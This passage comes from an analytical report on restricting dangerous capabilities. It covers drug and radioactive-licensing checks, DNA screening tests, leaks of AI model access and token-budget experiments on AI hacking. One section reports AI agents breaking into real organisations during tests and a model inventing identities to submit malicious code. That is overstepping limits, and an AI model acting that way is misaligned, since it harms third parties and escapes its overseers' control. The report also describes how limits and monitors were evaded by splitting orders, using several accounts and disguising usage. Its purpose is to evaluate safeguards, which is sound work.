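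The stricter check was hard to evaluate because so few patients were still taking these medicines. Fewer than 150 remained when manufacturers stopped making all of the products in September 2024, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. The FDA had not asked them to stop. The burden of the new rules may have contributed, but so may a general move away from opioids.

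### The inspector general's review of REMS

The same lack of evidence affected many other medicines. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined assessments of 49 of the 199 programmes the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2011. Only seven of the 49 were meeting all their goals, as BioCentury's *OIG questions effectiveness of REMS* reports.

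The other 42 had not necessarily failed. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, according to testimony by NCHR, a health research centre, so in many cases nobody could tell whether the programme had failed. The inspector general made seven recommendations and the FDA accepted six. One was that the FDA should find out whether a programme was working without waiting for the next scheduled assessment. Six years later, Rollman and colleagues looked at the fentanyl programme and found little evidence that the FDA had acted on this advice.

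More checks do not guarantee better compliance. The NCHR witness, a former hospital pharmacist, said that some orders for restricted drugs had taken an hour or more to process, in shifts with over 300 orders to verify. An eight-hour shift with that many orders allows about a minute and a half for each. She thought that staff under such pressure might not always follow the rules. If they also fill in the form as though they had, the programme's records will not show the breach.

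### Radioactive sources: three undercover tests

Covert tests avoid the problem of relying on forms, because the investigator knows that the application should be refused. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has run three such tests on the American system for licensing radioactive materials. Hospitals and industry use these materials for treatment, sterilisation and surveying oil wells, but someone could also scatter them with explosives in a "dirty bomb". A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from one of the many states that issue their own under an agreement with it.

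The licence specifies a type and quantity of material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains that the rules sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Controls become stricter as the quantity rises. GAO's tests concerned category 3, which Physics Today describes as less than ten times the amount that can cause permanent injury. Dispersing even one category 3 quantity could cost billions of dollars, according to GAO's findings in HSToday.

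In the first test, which PBS News Hour (2007) reported, the NRC granted a licence to investigators posing as businessmen from West Virginia. They did not get a licence in Maryland, which did its own licensing and told them that inspectors would have to visit their premises as part of a seven-month process. The NRC responded by requiring a face-to-face meeting for every licence request, but Senator Coleman called its remedies "baby steps".

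The second test, reported in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), used three fictitious companies. Two failed to get a licence, but the third obtained one for a category 3 quantity, even though an official had visited the site. Suppliers then agreed to sell GAO enough material to reach category 2 in total. According to the NRC, the state's inquiry concluded that the official who visited the site had not followed all the state's procedures. White (2016), writing for the NRC, stressed that only one of the three attempts had succeeded, but acknowledged that the category 2 quantity would have posed a higher risk and required extra security.

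Starting in 2020, GAO set up five shell companies in four states for its third test, according to the NRC. This time GAO received category 3 material, in more than one shipment. It published its report in July 2022, fifteen years after the first test. Federal Times reported in *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* that suppliers still had to verify a buyer's licence independently only for categories 1 and 2.

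GAO recommended that the NRC immediately extend this verification to category 3. According to GAO, the NRC preferred its normal rule-making process and planned to have new rules by late 2023, but planned no immediate correction. The chair of the NRC (2023) sent GAO an account of the NRC's actions in January 2023. The requirement for face-to-face meetings had also been a sensible remedy, but it applied to granting licences, and the remaining weakness was in sales.

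### Small purchases that add up

A rule that applies to each purchase separately can't control the total a buyer acquires. Suppose strict checks begin at 10 units. A buyer approved for up to 9 could order 9 from each of three suppliers and get 27 units without triggering those checks.

Buying from several suppliers is easier for an attacker than pooling several accounts with one supplier, because each extra account needs a new identity. If every supplier accepts the same approval, the attacker has to obtain it only once, and the only expense that grows with the total is the goods themselves. Halving the amount each supplier may sell then only doubles the number of orders the attacker must place.

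Making applications harder to fake still increases the one-off effort of faking one, but the direct remedy for repeated orders is a running total of each buyer's purchases across all suppliers. The central pharmacy for sodium oxybate can keep one because it is the only seller. Where there are many sellers, they all have to report to the same place before they deliver. For radioactive materials, independent licence verification would confirm what the buyer may own, but to catch repeated orders, the regulator would also need to record each sale and subtract it from the buyer's allowance. Extending strict checks to smaller quantities also helps, although it leaves the same gap below the new threshold, where an attacker needs more purchases and runs more risk of being noticed.

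An organisation approved by several AI companies presents the same problem. Each company can add up the organisation's use of its own model, but not its use of other companies' models. To calculate a combined total, the companies would have to share customer information with their rivals, and they have no common unit for measuring the use of different models.

### Synthetic DNA: 36 of 38 suppliers

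Companies that make DNA to order usually compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This screening was long voluntary in the United States. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol but can only ask one another to comply. A company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. Gammack runs a DNA company, so he has a commercial reason to want rules that bind his competitors, though he could still be right about the incentive.

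In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested these checks with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. Thirty-six companies shipped the fragments, and only one detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024). These results reflect screening as of October 2023 (UNMC).

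Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped the order, as did 24 of the 25 other companies. Consortium membership made almost no difference here, though it may well matter for orders that are easier to recognise. Part of the difficulty, again, is that each supplier sees only its own share of what a customer buys. Esvelt did not put all the blame on the companies, many of which were screening at their own expense while governments required nothing of the industry as a whole.

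### The new American screening policy and its gaps

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also published the scheme for biological AI tools. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it. These suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job unless an approved screening system has authorised it, except for limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

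The policy also makes covert testing routine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both suppliers and their screening systems, so companies will no longer just certify themselves. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that Esvelt welcomes it but warns that a customer could still split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use and does not cover other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time.

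Congress could close the funding gap. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants it merged with a House bill and passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Even then, buyers could avoid the rules by ordering from foreign suppliers. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

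The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty if foreign companies have to screen to sell to American customers. That would work better on suppliers who want those customers than on a small company that serves only its own country.

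### From a covert test to a failure rate

A successful covert purchase proves that a check can fail but gives much less information about how often it fails. One success in GAO's three licence applications is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, at 95% confidence, even if the three were a random sample of possible applications. The DNA test was much larger and leaves little doubt that most suppliers would have filled that order at that time. But all the companies received a similar kind of order from one research team, so the test's 95% failure rate can't be generalised to all dangerous orders. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a more informative design for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes varying both the customers and the risk of the sequences, which can show whether the check on the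 buyer or the check on the order failed.

Real attackers may succeed more or less often than investigators. GAO's staff know the regulations well and don't risk prison, whereas a criminal may be clumsy or lose their nerve. But a criminal can keep trying for years, bribe an employee or steal from someone who already has the product. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, which a covert test doesn't measure. A check that fails 1% of the time may let more people through than one that fails 95% of the time, if hundreds try to get past the first and nobody tries to get past the second.

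Passing a test is also weak evidence unless there are many attempts. If a supplier refuses all of *n* independent test applications, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30 refusals, the rate could still be about 10%, and an AI company that wanted to show a rate below 1% would need about 300. The company would have to use outside testers and keep the tests secret from the staff who review applications. It would also have to include honest applicants, because otherwise staff could pass by refusing everyone.

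These results fit the earlier prediction that investigators would find more failures than a supplier's records suggest, although the fentanyl evidence came from insurance claims and involved doctors who mostly meant well. Repeating the same test would show whether a remedy had worked, even if the results couldn't be used to estimate how often real attackers succeed. GAO's three tests were too far apart and too different in method to show a trend. NIST's testing of DNA suppliers could show one if NIST sends comparable orders every year and publishes how many the suppliers fill.

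## Case reports: insiders, leaks and copies

A covert test ends when the investigator receives the goods, but a case report of a real failure also covers what harm the product did, who noticed, and whether anyone could get it back. The six cases here range from anthrax to AI models, and they differ most in whether the product could be recovered.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, sent the letters alone. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and looked after the flask from which, according to the department, the spores descended. If the department is right, the attacker had access to anthrax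 through his job and did not need to deceive a supplier.

Doctors discovered the anthrax attack only about two weeks after the first letters were postmarked on 18 September. They had mistaken the earliest skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. In early October, a Florida hospital found anthrax in Robert Stevens, a photo editor who had inhaled the spores. By then nobody could recall the spores. They contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution.

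The power to revoke access was of little use during the years it took investigators to find the source. They looked into more than 1,000 people, including another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared, and genetic tests did not lead them to Ivins's flask until 2007. Ivins kept his access in the meantime. The Army gave him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the letters, according to CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues In Anthrax Case*. The Army withdrew his access to the strain in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, and suspended him from all laboratories the following March because he had not promptly reported an accident.

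Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had asked the National Academies to examine the scientific evidence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) took no view on anyone's guilt, but found that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it, partly because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The committee also thought the Justice Department had overstated the genetic evidence that Ivins submitted a misleading sample to investigators.

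The department's case also relies on Ivins's unexplained nights alone in the laboratory before each mailing, and on ruling out everyone else who could have reached the flask. Ruling out the others works only if the list of people with access is complete. ProPublica's *Secret Reports: With Security Spotty, Many Had Access to Anthrax* gives some reason to doubt that it was, because it describes loose Army security in the years before the attacks. The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory is stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent it. The strain in the letters came from a 1981 outbreak in Texas, the only natural outbreak of it on record. So either an approved scientist sent the letters or a laboratory lost control of its stock.

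A quantity limit would probably not have helped. The National Research Council found that the flask was not the immediate source of the spores, so if the spores did descend from it, someone must have taken a sample and grown more. Even a laboratory that weighed its stock every night might not notice such a small loss. Model weights pose a similar problem, because someone who takes one copy can make more.

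### Tighter rules for laboratories and their cost

A panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, found that Ivins had left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. He named a psychiatrist he had seen, but the background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed waivers that allowed them to. In his final months at the laboratory, colleagues saw him deteriorate and did not report it. The panel concluded that a proper check would have kept him away from anthrax.

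But the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed, and its chairman had advised the FBI on the case. Anyone who reads a culprit's file will find warning signs in it. How useful those signs are depends on how many harmless scientists also have them, which the panel could not learn by reviewing one man. Refusing everyone with a psychiatric history would exclude many harmless scientists and give those who need treatment a reason to avoid or hide it.

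The United States already regulated dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, before the anthrax letters of 2001. Under a 1996 law, the government listed the agents, regulated transfers between laboratories and set training requirements, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Controls on transfers do little to stop an insider who takes material from his own laboratory. After the letters, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which restricted who could have access to the agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. The National Academies report that the rules now include background checks and personnel reliability programmes, which keep assessing people after they are approved. Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release.

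Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how the new laws affected research by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. Each million dollars of funding produced 17 anthrax papers before the laws and only three afterwards, according to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*. For Ebola the number fell from 14 to six, while the number for a comparison field did not change. The cost of an anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000.

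The laws probably explain only part of that increase. The total number of papers rose. If the number of anthrax papers rose too, anthrax funding must have grown more than fivefold for papers per dollar to fall so far. A field whose funding grows that quickly will spend some of the money on buildings, equipment and inexperienced staff. The comparison field accounts for this only if its funding grew as fast. Still, researchers told Casman, one of the paper's authors, that record-keeping was taking up their time, so the laws did impose a burden, though its size is uncertain.

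Counting papers also captures only part of what institutions lose under the rules. In *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies*, Berger (2018) also asked institutions about indirect losses, such as abandoned projects, missed training and no longer being able to work with these agents at all. The benefit of the rules is even harder to measure, because attacks like the one in 2001 were so rare beforehand that several decades without one afterwards would not show that the rules had prevented any.

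### Cobalt Strike: a vetted product and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for penetration testing that lets a company's hired testers control a computer remotely, as a real intruder would. According to Dark Reading's *Google Releases YARA Rules to Disrupt Cobalt Strike Abuse* (2022), criminals used it so often that its publisher, Fortra, began vetting buyers, and the criminals responded by switching to cracked copies, which are altered to run without a licence. The UK's National Crime Agency says pirated copies had been in use since the mid-2010s. The legal version comes with training guides and videos, so a criminal who obtained a copy needed little skill or money.

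Google found 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike in circulation. Bitdefender's *34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike hacking tool found in the wild* quotes Greg Sinclair, a Google engineer, who considered them as powerful as the licensed product but hard to upgrade. Paying customers mostly run recent versions, so security teams can search for the old ones and leave legitimate testers alone.

By 2023, investigators had linked the ransomware groups that used the cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, according to *Microsoft receives court order to disrupt infrastructure from ransomware groups targeting hospitals* (Becker's Hospital Review). (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) In April that year, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information on threats, announced joint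 legal and technical action in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (Microsoft, 2023). A US court allowed them to cut criminals off from the servers that controlled the copies.

In June 2024 the National Crime Agency coordinated a week of action against 690 unauthorised installations of Cobalt Strike in 27 countries and took down 593 of them, or 86%. Early in 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* claimed that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. A typical malicious server stayed online for less than a week after detection in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide.

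The organisations that ran the campaign reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover only servers that investigators could find. Part of the 80% fall may reflect criminals who hid better or moved to another tool. Microsoft expected the abuse to continue on new servers, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023). The court's reach was also limited, since the seized domains were generally under American jurisdiction, as Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive. Even so, a fall of close to 80% would be a considerable success, given that the product had circulated outside its maker's control for years.

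The takedowns did not remove the copies of Cobalt Strike that criminals already had, so a criminal who lost a server could install the program on another. They partly worked because Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server on the internet, where investigators can look for it. A stolen AI model can run on a computer with no internet connection. Investigators might still find servers that carry out attacks with the model's help, but they may not be able to tell from those servers which model was used.

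### Satellite navigation: a restriction that outsiders undid

Sometimes outsiders get around a restriction without stealing anything. Until May 2000, the United States made its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for the public. The satellites broadcast errors that only receivers approved by the military could remove.

Anyone with a receiver at a known location could measure those errors. For example, if a GPS receiver at a lighthouse gives a position 60 metres too far north, ships nearby are getting nearly the same error from the same satellites. The lighthouse can broadcast the difference by radio, and each ship can then shift its own reading 60 metres south to get close to its true position. The US Coast Guard ran such a network, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. The restriction still inconvenienced people without the extra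 equipment, but it did little to stop a determined user. President Clinton ended it in 2000.

An AI company faces a similar problem if outsiders can rebuild a restricted ability from a public model, for instance by adding their own tools or training it further on a restricted model's answers. But the comparison is loose, because one correction repaired the GPS signal for every ship in the area, while a safeguard classifier withholds each risky answer separately. Recovering one answer does not reveal the rest.

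### Leaked weights and a borrowed login

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, anyone could download the weights from the internet. Presumably an approved researcher, or someone who had got the files from one, had passed them on. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

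When a supplier hands out a model's weights, its security depends on the least careful recipient. Suppose each approved researcher has a 1% chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. With 50 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. With 500, it is over 99%. If the supplier gave those 500 people logins instead, it should expect about five to leak, but it could cancel those logins and keep the other 495 customers.

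LLaMA is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm they do. It was far less capable than the models that companies now restrict. Meta also published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July, so the leak gave the public a model of this kind only a few months before Meta did.

Claude Mythos is a contrasting case because Anthropic kept the weights. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic supplied only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the outsiders belonged to a private online group and had been using the model since the day it was announced, through the access of a member who did contract work for Anthropic. The group could reportedly use other unreleased Anthropic models too. Anthropic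 said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a contractor's environment, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*.

The group reportedly used Mythos only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was meant to keep Anthropic from noticing. If so, the plan made sense, because a classifier that looks for dangerous requests should not flag a simple website, and the request does not reveal who typed it. To catch such users, a supplier has to monitor who is using each login as well as what they ask for. But these articles all retell Bloomberg's story, which relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

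The two leaks mostly fit the earlier prediction that leaked weights would spread within days and that trouble from shared logins would end soon after the supplier noticed. LLaMA fits it well. In the Mythos case, Anthropic, unlike Meta, could end the access, but its published statement did not say whether it had. The access lasted from the announcement until at least the time of the report. Being able to cancel a login in seconds is a great advantage only if the supplier quickly learns that the login is being misused.

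Users whose logins are cancelled keep what they have already learned. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An intruder who had found similar flaws before losing access could still exploit them until Mozilla fixed them and people updated their browsers.

Later claims that resellers were offering access to Mythos are unconfirmed. A reseller could easily supply a weaker model under the same name, and many buyers would not be able to tell.

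### When the model breaks out during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. We'd expect this order if AI incidents are mostly revealed by people other than the user.

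Other admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute ran another test that July, in which Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe.

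Vetting customers would not prevent incidents like these, because no customer was involved. Laboratories that handle pathogens distinguish biosecurity, which keeps dangerous people away from the pathogen, from biosafety, which keeps the pathogen from escaping while honest people work with it. A verification programme is the equivalent of biosecurity. To prevent break-ins during testing, a company needs the equivalent of biosafety, such as test environments with no route to real organisations and staff who can stop a model immediately.

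OpenAI has since given four outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls "deep access" to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. They may well notice problems OpenAI's own staff miss. But evaluators need access to things the company keeps from its customers, and the outsiders who used Mythos Preview got in through someone who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. Outside evaluations can therefore add to the risk from insiders, and the company needs to vet and monitor its evaluators at least as carefully as its customers.

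### The cases that nobody writes up

Case reports cover only failures that somebody discovered. They make restrictions look worse than they are by leaving out successes, such as a microbiologist who works with anthrax for 30 years and harms no one, or a criminal who tries to buy Cobalt Strike, fails the check and gives up. They also leave out failures that nobody discovered, which makes restrictions look better. If no one had spoken to Bloomberg, the Mythos group might have gone on building websites, and Anthropic's restrictions would have had no publicly known failures.

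Like covert purchases, case reports show what can happen but not how often. One misuse among 100 people with access for a year is a rate a thousand times higher than one among 10,000 people over ten years, though the two reports could read the same. Calculating a rate requires a count of the people with access and a record of every loss, including minor ones. American laboratories must report each theft, loss or release of a select agent, which provides part of this information. AI has no reporting as regular yet. California has alleged that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", but that figure comes from a lawsuit the state is trying to win, and it does not include the number of tests that passed without trouble.

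## Experiments: does the danger of an AI model depend on the amount used?

To see how risk changes with the amount of use, an experimenter can give the same model a small budget, then a large one, and compare what it does. Case reports can't show this because nobody in them set out to vary the amount. Researchers have run these experiments most thoroughly for computer attacks, which they can test safely on practice networks.

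### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's computers. The attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes.

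AISI limits each run by tokens, the chunks of text by which suppliers charge. The count includes everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. A long attack involves far more text than the model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces older text with a summary that the model writes. This lets a single run continue for up to 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the simulation, doing so in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few runs,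 the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial system, which no earlier model had completed.

The models got further with larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so this particular attack did have a threshold. But models still completed many of the steps with fewer, and a real intruder who only wants to steal some files may not need to take over the whole network.

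The practice network was also an easy target because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, a longer attack gives staff more time to notice it, so extra tokens might help an attacker less than they did here.

### Why there is no obvious place for a limit

AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks, in which they have to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the testing firm Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rate by roughly the same amount. If *S* is the success rate and *T* the token budget, then

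*S* = *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is the gain from each doubling. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the limit from 50 million tokens to 25 million would reduce the success rate only from 30% to about 25%. To get it back down to 5%, the supplier would have to take away 96% of everyone's allowance.

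The hacking curve has the opposite shape to paracetamol's. Each extra token adds less danger than the one before, and the curve has no flat part at the start to indicate where to set a limit.

This smooth curve is compatible with each task having its own threshold. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any model needed was higher for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. Because the thresholds differ, each increase in the budget lets models solve a few more tasks. For example, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A token limit could therefore block a long attack but leave shorter ones possible, and an attacker can often choose a shorter one.

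It is unclear how fast the thresholds rise. AISI's fitted relationship implies that work that takes a person a week needs at most about 40 times as many tokens as work that takes an hour. But AISI's examples go from millions of tokens for an hour to billions for a week, which is usually a much steeper rise.

Extra computation does not help with everything. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They counted a model's score as levelled off if, at the rate of improvement over the last doubling of tokens, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step attack, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five had levelled off because it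 apparently could go no further, and the newer version of Mythos Preview because it was close to the maximum score.

On a set of difficult medical questions, by contrast, the performance of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. According to AISI, computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. A model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback. If performance levels off as early for dangerous advice, a token limit would do almost nothing to prevent it, because many people use more than 16,000 tokens in an afternoon.

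### Paying for more attempts at a hard problem

Mathematics offers a harmless way to study what a model can do when more money is spent on running it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The researchers then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems.

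| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports costs that show how blurred a threshold can be. The same model solved problem 74 once for $47 and once for $271. A limit of $100 would have stopped 12 of the 14 successful attempts, but problem 74 would still have been solved, because two attempts at it cost less.

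Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none. By the 3/*n* rule for covert tests, its average chance of success on those problems was probably below 2% per attempt. The earlier calculation for a thousand copies assumed that every attempt has some chance of success. If a task is beyond the model, more attempts raise the cost without making success more likely.

Spending the full $220,000 produced two and a half times as many solutions as the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000. These figures don't establish a dose-response curve, because the researchers varied the budgets informally and spent some of the money solving the same problems again. Adamczewski and Bloom think the results indicate that spending more produces more solutions, and they would like this tested systematically.

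The researchers also had trouble enforcing the dollar limit, because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices. They charged its use at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572, and the researchers had to disallow a $405 solution to problem 1. A supplier that sets its safety limit in dollars would have to revise it every time prices changed.

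Many short runs cannot always replace one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with separate attempts that used the same total budget. Separate attempts worked best on written questions and worst on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work, such as repairing software. If each copy had to start from scratch, this would make it harder to get round a limit by using many accounts. But an attacker could save the summary of a long run from one account and continue from it in the next, so the limit would again depend on knowing that both accounts belonged to the same person.

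### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the hacking tests the model does the work itself, but a beginner who asks a model how to grow a virus still has to do the laboratory work, so the amount of help might matter differently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor and could try as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers.

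The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Given these results, AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks proved much harder. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

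AI may have helped a little. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, although this difference could just about be chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, which estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

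Participants used from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and heavier users were not significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The evidence is weak because the estimate favoured heavier use and had a wide margin of error. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and someone whose cells kept dying would probably ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The trial randomised only whether people had AI at all. A better test would randomly assign them different token allowances.

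The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it is also out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Later models may help beginners considerably more, and people have had longer to learn how to use them. The result is best treated as an estimate for beginners using mid-2025 models, and it provides little evidence about how much a trained biologist would benefit.

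### What removing the safeguards changes

The published evidence suggests that removing safeguards can matter more than any plausible change in the amount of use. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block risky requests outright. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the classifiers stopped the model on offensive hacking tasks, but the test did not include anyone trying to evade them, as a determined user would.

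In normal use, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers caught. The news site CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while Mythos Preview averaged close to 10. That comparison is indirect because approved users got Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. Fable 5.1 was to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking other risky requests. Anthropic is thus adjusting the safeguards by type of request, which a limit on tokens cannot do.

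None of these comparisons also varies the token budget. It would be useful to run one model on the same tasks with its safeguards on and off, at several token budgets, with testers trying hard to get past them. A limit on use would add little protection if a skilled tester got past the safeguards after a few thousand tokens, but if it took millions, the limit and the classifiers could reinforce each other.

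### Whether a token limit could spare defenders

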